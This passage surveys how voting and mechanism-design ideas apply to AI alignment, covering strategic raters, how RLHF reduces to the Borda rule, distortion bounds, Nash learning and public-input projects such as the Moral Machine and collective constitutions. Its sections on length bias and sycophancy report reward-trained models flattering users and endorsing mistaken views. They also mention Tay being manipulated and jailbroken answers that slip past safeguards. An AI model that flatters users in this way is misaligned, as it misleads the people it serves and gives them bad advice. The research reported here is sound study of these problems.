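The council can't simply hand the money back, either. Suppose it splits Ana's $10 between Ben and Cara. Ben could then report $14 for the road, which would raise Ana's payment to $19 without changing the decision and increase his share from $5 to $9.50. To keep reports truthful, the money has to leave the group or go back in amounts that don't depend on the recipient's own report. *Undominated Groves Mechanisms* (Guo, Markakis and colleagues, 2013) notes that payments of this kind generally don't add up to zero. If Ana's $10 leaves the town, the three residents end up with a combined gain of $10, the same as if the council had chosen the road and collected no payments. This is less of a problem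 in large groups, where one person's report rarely changes the result.

Collusion is harder to deal with. If Ben and Cara both report $50 for the road, it wins easily. Removing either of them wouldn't change that, so neither pays anything.

Even without collusion, people in experiments often don't realize that reporting truthfully is in their interest. *The Pivotal Mechanism Versus the Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (Homma, Shen et al., 2018) reviews the evidence. When Attiyeh and colleagues explained the rules to groups of five or ten people, fewer than 10% of bids were truthful. In Kawagoe and Mori's experiment, the share of truthful bids rose from 16% to 47% when people were also given tables of what each bid would earn them.

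Homma and colleagues then gave such tables to pairs of people deciding whether to go ahead with a project that cost 20 and was worth 9 to one of them and 13 to the other. They compared Clarke's payments with asking each person for a contribution. With Clarke's payments, pairs went ahead with the worthwhile project more often, but they ended up with less of the possible gain.

### Votes that get more expensive

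Quadratic voting also charges people for influence, but in a simpler way. Anyone can buy as many votes as they like, and the total cost is the square of the number of votes:

| Votes | Total cost | Cost of the last vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $1 | $1 |
| 2 | $4 | $3 |
| 3 | $9 | $5 |
| 4 | $16 | $7 |
| 5 | $25 | $9 |

Suppose the choice is between the park and the road, and everyone thinks one more vote has a 40% chance of deciding it. An extra vote is worth $8 to Ana, whose gap is 20 units, and $2 to Ben or Cara, whose gaps are 5. Ana buys four votes and the others buy one each, so the park wins four to two. Each person's votes are roughly proportional to how much they care, because the cost of the next vote rises steadily. At a flat price, anyone who found the first vote worth buying would want the second as well.

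The economist Glen Weyl and the mathematician Steven Lalley proved that quadratic voting works well in large populations under certain assumptions. But in a town of three, residents could easily disagree about their chances of changing the result, and someone who thought a vote was hopeless would buy too few votes. Friends can also save money by splitting their purchases. Four votes cost Ana $16, but if she buys two and a friend buys two, they cost $8 in total.

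Surveys usually replace the money with a fixed budget of credits to spend across several questions. This removes the advantage of being rich but also hides differences in how much people care overall. Suppose each resident has 100 credits to vote for or against the three projects. Ana would buy about 7.5 votes for the park and 6.6 against the road. Ben and Cara would each buy the same numbers the other way round, and the road would win. A fixed budget therefore has much the same effect as the equal-variance rule.

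Quadratic voting seems to measure the relative strength of one person's preferences better than ordinary ratings do. In *I can show what I really like*, Ti-Chung Cheng and colleagues (2021) asked people about nine kinds of charitable cause and had them divide real money between charities. Quadratic votes matched the donations better than answers on a five-point scale did, if people had enough credits. David Quarfoot and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned Americans to a quadratic voting survey or a ratings survey, and concluded that quadratic voting gave a clearer picture of the people who felt most strongly.

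These studies test whether people can express their preferences, not whether they would be honest if the result mattered to them. Politicians in Colorado had more at stake in 2019, when the 41 Democrats in the state's House of Representatives each received 100 tokens to spend on 107 bills competing for funding. An equal-pay bill came first with 60 votes. The votes gave a clear order of priorities, but nobody had an independent measure of what the politicians wanted.

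### Paying for honest answers

When the council only wants to know what something is worth to a resident, it can give the resident a financial incentive to answer honestly. In the 1964 Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, the owner of an object names a selling price, and the interviewer then draws an offer at random. If the offer is above the named price, the owner sells and receives the full offer. Otherwise the owner keeps the object.

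Suppose Ana has a mug worth $5 to her. If she names $7 and the offer is $6, she misses a good sale. If she names $3 and the offer is $4, she sells at a loss. Naming $5 avoids both mistakes, and she can't gain by bargaining because her price doesn't affect the offer.

People don't always see this. Cason and Plott (2014) gave students a card they could exchange for exactly $2 and asked them to name a selling price under this procedure. Only about 17% named $2 on their first try. Many seem to have thought that a higher price would get them more money, as it would in an ordinary sale. Bohm, Lindén and Sonnegård (1997) found that people's selling prices also depended on the highest offer the procedure could draw, which shouldn't matter to someone who understands the procedure.

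Tideman and Plassmann cite proofs by Karni and Safra that the procedure can fail to reveal a lottery's true value to its owner if the owner gives probabilities distorted weights, as many people do. Some of the experiments that found preference reversals, in which people choose one bet but put a higher price on the other, used this procedure.

The procedure also needs something the respondent can buy or sell, so it can't be used to ask whether Ben prefers the road. The Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, works for questions whose answers nobody can check. Everyone answers the question and predicts how others will answer. They earn points for accurate predictions, and for giving an answer that turns out to be more common than people predicted. The score for answer k is

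ln(share of people who gave answer k / average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean.

The method relies on people treating their own tastes as evidence about other people's. Suppose residents who like the road best expect 35% of the town to agree with them, while everyone else expects 20%. A resident who likes the road best then expects 35% to say yes and the average prediction to be about 24%, so "yes" looks like a good answer. Someone who prefers another project expects 20% to say yes and the average prediction to be about 22%, so "no" looks better. The method rewards honesty if others are honest too and there are many respondents who would draw the same conclusions from the same evidence.

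John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) used the method in a survey of more than 2,000 American psychologists about questionable research practices. They told some respondents that the size of a donation to charity would depend on how truthful their answers were, as judged by this scoring. In that group, 22.5% admitted stopping data collection early because they had the result they wanted, compared with 15.6% in the group without the incentive. Admissions of falsifying data rose from 0.6% to 1.7%. On some other questions, the two groups hardly differed.

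People rarely confess to things they haven't done, so the higher figures are probably closer to the truth. But most respondents presumably believed without checking that honesty would raise their score, so a similar promise might have worked as well without the formula. The method would also work poorly for the town's decision, because a bonus of a few dollars won't keep Ben honest if a lie could get him the road.

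### Raters who want to steer an AI system

AI developers train systems on people's judgements of which answers are better, so a rater with strong opinions might misreport them to influence the result. The following example is adapted from *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025). Suppose a system can answer users in one of two ways. The first scores 0.5 for accuracy and 0.5 for friendliness, and the second scores 0.75 for accuracy and 0 for friendliness. One rater cares only about accuracy and the other only about friendliness. If both are honest, the first way has the higher total utility, 1 to 0.75. But if the rater who cares about accuracy pretends to dislike friendliness as much as they like accuracy, the two raters' reported views on friendliness cancel out. The second way then wins by 0.75 to 0.5, and the dishonest rater's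 true utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that even with more raters, a single rater can bring total utility close to zero by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody really cares about. They also use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to prove that with k raters, any strategyproof method (one where no rater can gain by lying) achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total utility in the worst case.

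Under one method, raters can gain very little by lying. The method uses each rater's comparisons to estimate how much weight they give to each feature, takes the median weight for each feature, and picks the behaviour that does best after allowing for errors in the estimates. Suppose five raters give friendliness weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. The median is 3, and the last rater can't raise it by claiming 100. Raters can gain by lying only because of estimation error, and the upper limit on that gain halves when each rater makes four times as many comparisons.

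This guarantee requires that the system can adjust each feature without affecting the others, but in practice a more detailed answer is usually longer. The method also comes close to the best total only if the median is close to the average, which it may not be. In the town, the residents value the park over the road by 20, −5 and −5. The average favours the park, but the median is −5, which favours the road, so Ana's strong preference counts no more than a weak one would.

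Feffer (2023) points out in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* that medians don't stop groups from colluding either. The article is mainly about a proposal to average people's preferences over how a self-driving car should behave in an unavoidable accident. If everyone is honest, a minority of 30% gets its way in fewer than 30% of decisions. If both groups misreport, a large enough majority can sometimes cancel out the minority's reports and get everything it wants.

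### What random dictatorship costs

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, look for rules that are fully strategyproof. They assume the system faces a stream of choices between two options, and each person's utility is a weighted sum of the options' features. They summarise the system's behaviour as a list of numbers, called its impact, which records how far its choices push each feature up or down on average. A person's expected benefit, compared with a system that chooses at random, is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the weight that person gives to the feature.

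Two systems with the same impact are equally good for everyone, so a designer can choose an impact first and then find a system that produces it. The possible impacts form a convex set, which makes it fairly easy to find the one with the highest total benefit. The designer can also add conditions, such as requiring that nobody does worse than they would under random choice.

The same framework gives a family of strategyproof rules. For each choice the system might face, people's weights determine which option they would vote for, and extra votes never make an option less likely to be chosen. Exaggerating a preference has no effect because the rule counts only which option each person prefers, not how strongly. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule these out because each choice has two options and the benefits add up across choices.

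Random dictatorship, which picks a person at random and does what they would want, belongs to this family. The developer can use a single model that answers with some randomness instead of holding a draw every time. This model can give everyone the same expected benefit as the draw, or come as close to it as we like.

Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated what this would cost using four sets of real choices. The loss is the share of the best possible total benefit that random dictatorship gives up, and the last column shows how people divided on an average choice:

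| What people chose between | Loss | Average split |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients who need a kidney | 15.7% | 83–17 |
| Chatbot answers | 26.0% | 80–20 |
| Recipients of donated food | 31.0% | 76–24 |
| Victims in trolley problems | 41.8% | 70–30 |

The more people agree, the less it matters whose wishes the system follows. The food data came from only 19 people, while the chatbot data came from 2,387.

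In theory the loss has no limit, and it is greatest when a few people care a lot and most people mildly disagree with them. In the town, drawing a name gives the park a one-third chance and the road a two-thirds chance, for an expected total of 13.3 units, while tossing a coin between the two would give 15. The four datasets don't show this pattern, though estimates based on choices can miss strong feelings in people who choose inconsistently.

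Ordinary training on pooled comparisons isn't strategyproof. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater who slightly prefers one kind of answer might choose it 73% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that such a rater always gains by acting as if the preference were stronger, for example by choosing it 95% of the time. The rater exaggerates only by more reliably picking the answer they prefer, so someone who concentrates harder would gain the same extra influence without meaning to. If all raters were perfectly consistent, they couldn't exaggerate any further, and ordinary training would be strategyproof.

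### Do raters actually lie?

Neither of these papers tested whether real raters misreport, and there seems to be little direct evidence that paid raters do so to steer a model. Most have little reason to, because one person's ratings are a small part of the data and the rater may never use the finished system.

Some people will put effort into corrupting an AI system when they can see the results. In March 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of releasing it on Twitter, after users deliberately got it to post racist messages. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack. Many of the messages came from users telling Tay to repeat what they wrote, so this isn't a case of false ratings.

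Elections give a better idea of how often people misreport when they have a reason to. Kawai and Watanabe (2013) estimated from Japanese election results that between 63% and 85% of voters were strategic, meaning they considered whether their vote could affect the result. Only 1.4% to 4.2% of those strategic voters voted for someone other than their favourite, since for most of them an honest vote was also the best tactic. If raters behave similarly, small organised groups are a greater threat to developers than ordinary raters acting alone.

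## What does an AI system learn from many people's comparisons?

Even if every rater is honest, raters disagree, and a developer who trains one system on their judgements has to combine them somehow. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps:

1. Collect comparisons. Raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one.
2. Train a reward model, a function r that gives every answer a score, to predict which answers the raters picked.
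3. Train the system to give answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

In the second step, the developer looks for the scores that minimise

the sum, over all comparisons, of ln(1 + e^−(r(picked) − r(rejected))).

This fits the Bradley–Terry model to the data. A comparison adds 0.69 to the sum if the two scores are equal, 0.13 if the picked answer is 2 points ahead, and 2.13 if it is 2 points behind. The formula doesn't depend on who the rater was. If Ana and Ben pick different answers, it treats them like one person who sometimes makes mistakes.

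### RLHF ranks answers by the Borda rule

Suppose the developer has unlimited data, every pair of answers comes up equally often, and each answer can have any score. Let P(a, b) be the share of comparisons between a and b that a wins. At the minimum, a tiny change to r(a) has no effect on the sum, so its derivative is zero. This gives, for every answer a,

sum over b of P(a, b) = sum over b of 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))).

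We count a's comparison with itself as a tie worth one half and include it in both sums. The left side is then a's win rate times the number of answers. The right side is the same increasing function of r(a) for every answer, so an answer with a higher win rate must have a higher score. Ranking options by their win rate is the Borda rule.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved this for RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*, although Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on ranking tournament players.

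If our three residents always pick the project they prefer, the road wins two-thirds of its comparisons, the clinic half and the park a third. The fitted scores are 0.47 for the road, 0 for the clinic and −0.47 for the park. From these scores, the model predicts the road will beat the clinic 61% of the time and the park 72% of the time. The road actually beats each of them 67% of the time, so the model matches the road's average win rate but not its win rate against either project.

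The third step can turn small differences in score into near certainty. Suppose the system starts by recommending each project a third of the time. Training multiplies each probability by e^(k × score) and rescales the results to add up to 1, where k is larger when the penalty for change is weaker. With k = 1, the system recommends the road 50% of the time, the clinic 31% and the park 19%. With k = 10, it recommends the road 99% of the time.

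### What the data don't record

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks users which answers they find more helpful. Most users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but seriously harms the students who need the money.

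The term "hidden context" refers to anything that affects raters' choices but isn't part of the reward model's input, including the rater's identity and the instructions the rater was following. For example, a public dataset from Anthropic combines comparisons by raters who looked for helpful answers with comparisons by raters who looked for harmless ones.

Their own method estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. On the Anthropic data, it detected the conflict between the two sets of instructions. In tests on real language models, penalising answers with a wide range of scores also made the reward model much less likely to favour "jailbroken" answers, which are given after a user has got round the system's safeguards. But the same penalty would count against the park, because the residents disagree about it more than about anything else.

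The developer could avoid the Borda rule by collecting numerical ratings instead of comparisons. If the developer fits scores to ratings by least squares, each answer's score approaches its average rating. The park would then come first in the town if everyone used the same scale.

### A second clinic

The Borda rule's dependence on other options is a particular problem for language models, which often produce many versions of the same answer. Dan, Eve and Femi's majority votes form a cycle, and each project wins half its comparisons, so RLHF gives all three the same score. If a second clinic is added that nobody can tell apart from the first, the park beats both clinics by two votes to one, and its win rate rises to 56%. The road loses to both, so its win rate falls to 44%. The park now comes first, although nobody has changed their mind.

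*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that adding a near-duplicate answer can substantially change the scores RLHF learns, even with unlimited data. Its remedy weights each answer by how much of the space of possible answers is closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Two similar answers then share the weight that one would have had. If the two clinics count for half each, all three projects are tied again.

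Procaccia and colleagues also tried this on answers to "Describe Paris", with a language model writing the answers and playing three types of rater. Standard training gave the highest average score to descriptions about romance, but after they added near-duplicates, descriptions about art came first. The weighted version gave roughly the same scores with and without the near-duplicates. Although the reward models were real neural networks, the raters were simulated, and the researchers say the experiment doesn't show how common the problem is in practice. The weights also depend on how the developer measures similarity, so two medical answers that differ only by the word "not" could count as near-duplicates.

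### Majority labels

RLHF can also go against a clear majority. In an example adapted from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025), three of five raters prefer a short answer to a long one. With only those two answers, the short one scores higher. The result changes if there is a third answer, a copy of the long one with a typo, that all five raters rank just below the original. The long answer then gets 7 Borda points, the short one 6 and the copy 2, so RLHF favours the long answer.

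Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before training the reward model. Halpern and colleagues explain that this replaces the Borda rule with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many others they beat in a majority vote. The short answer beats both others, so it ranks first.

However, a 51% majority now counts as much as a 99% majority. Duplicates can also still change the result. For example, Dan, Eve and Femi's park beats both clinics, while the road beats only the park.

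### When all the raters agree

If the reward model can score each answer independently, RLHF at least respects unanimous preferences, because the Borda rule does. In practice, the model has to score answers that no rater has seen, so it computes scores from features of the answers and cannot set each score independently.

Suppose the reward model adds up points for detail and warmth, with a weight for each. Two raters gain 1 unit from each point of detail and 2 from each point of warmth. A third loses 1 unit for each point of detail and doesn't care about warmth. They compare the answers to three questions:

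| Question | How the first answer differs from the second | Raters who prefer the first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 points more detailed | 2 of 3 |
| 2 | 20 points more detailed, 20 points warmer | 2 of 3 |
| 3 | 1 point less detailed, 1 point warmer | 3 of 3 |

The best-fitting weights are about 0.027 for detail and 0.014 for warmth. The reward model therefore scores the first answer to question 3 lower than the second, although all three raters prefer the first. The two answers are so similar that misranking them adds very little to the loss. The weights mainly reflect larger differences between answers, which the raters disagree about.

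*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that reward models of this kind can reverse a unanimous preference even when every rater compares every pair of answers. The result holds for the usual loss and a wide class of others. Any rule that picks such weights from majority preferences alone can fail in the same way. Ge and colleagues designed a rule that respects both unanimous preferences and consistent majorities, but it uses a voting procedure instead of minimising a loss.

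More flexible reward models don't remove the problem either. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) extends the result to polynomials of any fixed degree and to small neural networks. It also applies the result to training on written principles, where each principle is treated as a rater. In that setting, an answer could score higher than another despite being less helpful and more toxic.

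They found that changing the data can help. If the differences between the compared answers all have the same size and point in every direction equally often, then under some further assumptions a weighted sum of features never reverses a unanimous preference, though it can still go against a consistent majority. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) instead presents a training algorithm that reduces both kinds of violation.

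The impossibility results prove only that failures exist, so we can't infer from them how often deployed reward models make this mistake. Many developers train the features as well as the weights, which the simplest version of the theory leaves out.

### Long answers and flattering ones

Raters also share some habits that a developer may not want a system to learn. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found in *A Long Way to Go* that rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement they got from RLHF. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that both people and reward models sometimes rated a well-written answer that agreed with the user's mistaken view above a correct one.

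In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the updated model flattered users too much. The company said that a new reward signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of the model's answers, had probably contributed to the flattery.

Later that year, Myra Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. The models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who got flattering advice about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated the advice as better and trusted the model more, so a developer who trained on these ratings would get more flattery.

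Raters share these habits, so collecting more comparisons won't remove the habits' effect, and the third step of RLHF trains the system to write longer and more flattering answers. The participants may have accurately reported what they enjoyed reading, but few people would say on reflection that they want bad advice about their friends.

### How consistent choices hide strong feelings

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) works out how much total utility RLHF can lose when people disagree. It assumes that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry model, all with the same consistency β.

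Dividing the residents' utilities by 20 puts them in this range. RLHF's choice for the town then depends on β:

| β | Park's win rate | Clinic's win rate | Road's win rate | Highest score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 53.0% | 49.6% | 47.4% | Park |
| 5 | 50.5% | 50.7% | 48.8% | Clinic |
| 20 | 35.1% | 52.4% | 62.5% | Road |

When β is 1, everyone makes frequent mistakes, but Ana makes fewer because she cares more, and this is enough to put the park first. When β is 20, Ben and Cara almost always choose the road over the park, so their choices are nearly as consistent as Ana's.

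Gölz and colleagues proved that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion (the worst-case ratio of possible to achieved utility) below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

when there are many options. The limit is 1.08 for β = 1, 2.5 for β = 5 and 10 for β = 20. To see why, suppose that β is 20, a small minority loves one answer, and everyone else has a very slight preference for all the others. If the minority is the right size, every comparison splits evenly even though the minority's favourite has ten times the total utility of any other answer. Nothing in the data distinguishes it from the rest.

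Without the penalty for moving away from the system's earlier behaviour, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of this limit. For large β, it can be at least about β, which is twice the limit. When there is a restriction on how far the system can move from its earlier behaviour, the distortion can grow exponentially with β.

Suppose most people love answer C, mildly like A and get nothing from B, while a tiny minority loves B. Raters nearly always compare A and B with C and hardly ever with each other. A and B both usually lose, but the minority can give B a slightly higher win rate than A. This does no harm if the system can learn to say C. But if C is so unlike the system's earlier behaviour that the restriction rules it out, RLHF makes the system say B, even though most people would prefer A.

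The example requires the raters to see answers very different from those the system usually gives. Developers often collect comparisons of the system's own answers instead, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be in that case.

### A lottery that no other lottery beats

Nash learning from human feedback reaches the limit exactly, with or without a restriction on how far training can move the system. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proposed replacing the reward model with a preference model, which predicts how likely a random person is to prefer one answer to another. The developer then trains the system against rival versions of itself, and each version scores a point when its answer is preferred. Training aims for a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side could do better by changing how it answers.

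Without any restriction, the result is what voting theorists call a maximal lottery. If we draw one option from this lottery and one from any other, a random person will prefer the option from the maximal lottery at least half the time. If one option beats every other in a majority vote, it gets all the probability. For Dan, Eve and Femi, each project gets a probability of one third.

Our original residents also form a cycle when β is 5, because their mistakes make some of the votes close. The road beats the park with 52% of the choices, the park beats the clinic with 53%, and the clinic beats the road with 55%. The maximal lottery gives the park a 47% chance, the road 32% and the clinic 21%, for an expected total of 15.5 units on the original scale. RLHF would choose the clinic, which is worth 14. But when β is 20, the road clearly wins both of its votes, so Nash learning chooses it too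 and the town loses half the possible benefit.

Nash learning is less sensitive than RLHF to small changes in who the raters are. In an example from Munos and colleagues, three groups of nearly equal size each favour a different answer. A tiny change in the groups' sizes makes RLHF switch entirely from one answer to another, but changes the equilibrium's probabilities only slightly. Adding an exact copy of an answer doesn't affect a maximal lottery, but Halpern and colleagues note that adding a near-copy can, however close it is to the original.

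The distortion bounds are theorems about a single question with a fixed list of answers. The evidence from real models is more limited. Munos and colleagues trained systems to summarise text and used another language model to judge the results. Maura-Rivero and colleagues report controlled experiments in which Nash-style training followed majorities and handled cycles better than standard RLHF.

### A guarantee for every group

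A result that is good on average can still be bad for some people. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, October 2026) extends the guarantee to groups. The method needs one comparison per person and a list of groups, which may overlap. The system learns to answer according to the groups a user belongs to.

With enough data, each group's distortion is no worse than the limit that Gölz and colleagues found for the whole population. Brodkey and colleagues measure a group's distortion by comparing its total utility with what it would get from the single lottery that suits it best. If the members of a group share a favourite answer that the system can give, the group's loss approaches zero. The amount of data required grows slowly with the number of groups but is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group.

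The researchers tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using the ratings to simulate one comparison from each person. They measured distortion in six overlapping groups, including groups defined by age and by coffee expertise. In the worst-served group, distortion averaged 1.08 with their method, 1.28 with Nash learning, and 1.12 when everyone was served a random coffee. Nash learning therefore left its worst-served group worse off than a random choice would have.

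In a second test, a language model rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing people of different ages and backgrounds. The figures were 1.07 for the new method, 1.36 for Nash learning and 1.74 for random answers. Both tests used a short, fixed list of options, so the method still needs testing on a language model that is free to write any answer. Brodkey and colleagues also chose the coffee groups by judgement after looking at part of the data.

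### Keeping the disagreement

Other methods also try to avoid averaging away people's disagreements. One kind of training concentrates on whichever group the model currently serves worst. This protects minorities but can leave everyone else much worse off. In the town, the lottery that does most for the worst-off resident has a 20% chance of choosing the park and an 80% chance of choosing the road. Its expected total is 12 units instead of 20.

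A developer who uses the reward model's prediction errors to measure how badly a group is doing faces another problem. When a group's members choose almost at random, their choices are hard to predict however good the system's answers are, so training could concentrate on a group that hardly cares which answer it gets.

A developer can also train several reward models, usually by dividing raters into groups by demographics or past choices and training one model for each group. But people in the same group may still disagree. Halpern and colleagues describe a method that finds a small set of reward models without grouping the raters. The models' combined choices match the percentage of raters who prefer each option. Different populations can produce the same percentages, though, so the models needn't correspond to any real group of people.

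With several reward models, it is also unclear which one the system should follow. It could show the user several answers, write a compromise, ask which point of view the user prefers or pick a model at random. Showing several answers keeps the disagreement visible but gives the user more to read. A compromise could be an option that is nobody's favourite, such as the clinic.

Personalisation estimates a separate reward function for each user. No single user makes enough comparisons to train a whole model, so developers usually describe each user by a few numbers, such as weights on a set of shared reward functions, and estimate those numbers from a handful of choices. Ana could then get answers that suit her without having to outvote other users.

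But the developer can learn little from a few choices about someone with unusual tastes, and has to keep information about every user. Halpern and colleagues also warn that personalised systems could narrow the range of information people see and reinforce what they already believe. If people like flattering advice, a system that fits each user's ratings more closely may flatter them more effectively.

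Personalisation also can't settle decisions that people have to share, such as the town's choice of project.

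## What has been found when the public is asked how AI should behave?

Comparisons show a developer which answers people pick, but not what rules they think an AI system should follow or what they would say after talking it over. Since 2018, researchers and AI companies have asked the public about both in several ways. Each time, they had to choose whom to ask and how to combine the replies, and no company was required to act on the results.

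### Forty million decisions about crashes

The Moral Machine was a website that showed visitors a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and asked whom it should kill. For example, the car could stay on course and kill two elderly pedestrians, or swerve and kill its young passenger. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues collected about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories and reported the results in *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018). Each scenario varied several features at once, so they could estimate how much each feature affected someone's chance of being spared.

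The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. Respondents were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. These preferences appeared in most of the world, but their strength varied. People in a group of mostly Asian and Middle Eastern countries cared much less about sparing the young. In countries with weaker legal institutions, people were more lenient towards pedestrians who crossed illegally.

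Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had already decided in 2017 that cars must not choose victims by age, sex or other personal features, so one of the public's strongest preferences contradicted official guidance. Noothigattu and colleagues (2018) used the decisions of 1.3 million visitors to estimate individual utility functions, averaged these into a single model and used it to choose between victims. Feffer criticised this kind of proposal for letting a majority cancel out a minority.

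The visitors had found the website themselves, and young men were heavily overrepresented. A more basic problem is that the scenarios forced people to choose between victims. When Bigman and Gray (2020) also let people say that the car should treat everyone equally, most chose that. The original data may therefore show how people choose between victims when they would rather treat them equally.

### A constitution from a thousand Americans

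Constitutional AI trains a model on written principles, which the model uses to criticise and compare its own answers. In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 American adults to help write the principles. Participants voted on statements about how an AI system should behave and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

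The voting platform, Polis, sorts people into groups that vote alike, in this case two. It scores each statement by multiplying the shares of each group that agree with it, much as Nash's rule multiplies utilities. Suppose our town has 1,000 residents like Ana, 1,000 like Ben and 1,000 like Cara, and Polis puts those like Ana in one group and the rest in the other. If 5% of the first group and 95% of the second agree that the town should build the road, the road scores 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.05. If 60% of each group agree that it should build the clinic, the clinic scores 0.36. The clinic therefore ranks higher, although more residents overall support the road (65% against 60%).

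Most statements had broad support. Anthropic reported that the groups split on whether an AI system should put the common good above individual rights, and on whether it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. The researchers left out statements that divided the groups, merged duplicates and reworded the rest as instructions. About half of the ideas in the resulting constitution were also in the one Anthropic's staff had written. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities.

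Anthropic then trained one small model on each constitution. The two did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The public's model showed less bias across nine social categories. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) takes the results as a sign that more democratic alignment is possible. They show that public input needn't make a model worse. But a constitution containing only statements both groups accept gives no guidance where the groups disagree, and nobody outside the United States had a vote.

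Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on accessibility for people with disabilities, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Other researchers are still working on how to draft constitutions from public input. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) proposes generating the principles from people's reasons and values.

### Conversations, values and shared statements

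Unlike most comparison data, the PRISM dataset records who said what. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, surveyed them about their backgrounds and what they wanted from a chatbot, and had them talk to 21 language models. In each conversation, participants rated several answers on a scale from 1 to 100. Which models were rated highest depended on who was rating and what they had chosen to talk about.

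PRISM was created as a resource for researchers rather than to change a particular model, and they have since used it to test personalised reward models. Its participants came from online recruitment platforms, mostly wrote in English and were concentrated in Britain and the United States. Their ratings may also not be comparable, since one person's 70 may mean the same as another's 50.

In a larger survey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) questioned 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 language models did. This limits what a model can learn from ratings of its answers, because if it offers four versions of much the same answer, a rater who wants something different can't show that by picking one.

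Moral graph elicitation asks people for values instead of preferences between answers. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman tried it with 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive prompts, including a request for advice from someone considering an abortion (*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, 2024). A chatbot interviewed each participant about what the model should pay attention to when answering. Someone might begin with "tell her abortion is wrong" and settle, after further questions, on helping her think through the decision with people she trusts. Participants then read stories about a person who moved from one value to another and said whether that person had become wiser.

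Each such judgement is an arrow from one value to another, and the values that many arrows point to rank highest. These values often came from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, although those women had no extra votes. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented and 89% thought the result was fair.

The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT* reports that OpenAI funded the trial. The institute later trained a small prototype on conversations built around explicit values, but OpenAI didn't base its own models on the graph. The approval figures are impressive for such topics, but they don't show that people would approve of the answers of a model trained on the graph. Two people who both value careful reflection may still want the model to give opposite answers.

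Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine drafts statements for a group to endorse. Each member writes an opinion, and a language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule called the Schulze method picks one. If one draft would beat each of the others in a head-to-head majority vote, this rule chooses it. The members then criticise the winning draft, and the system revises it. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested the system in Britain with more than 5,000 people, mostly in small groups discussing public policy.

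Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. But participants never spoke to each other, and the system didn't check their factual claims. A statement everyone can agree to may also leave the hardest questions undecided. Later work has tried to reduce the time people spend by having software discuss the issues for them.

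### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI publishes a document called the Model Spec that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares the Model Spec with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their choices, without reading the document. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time.

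Agreement was especially high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements involved political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure may overstate agreement with the document, though. OpenAI acknowledges that the model applying it had already been trained on human preference data, which probably affected how it applied the rules. A different model could produce a different figure.

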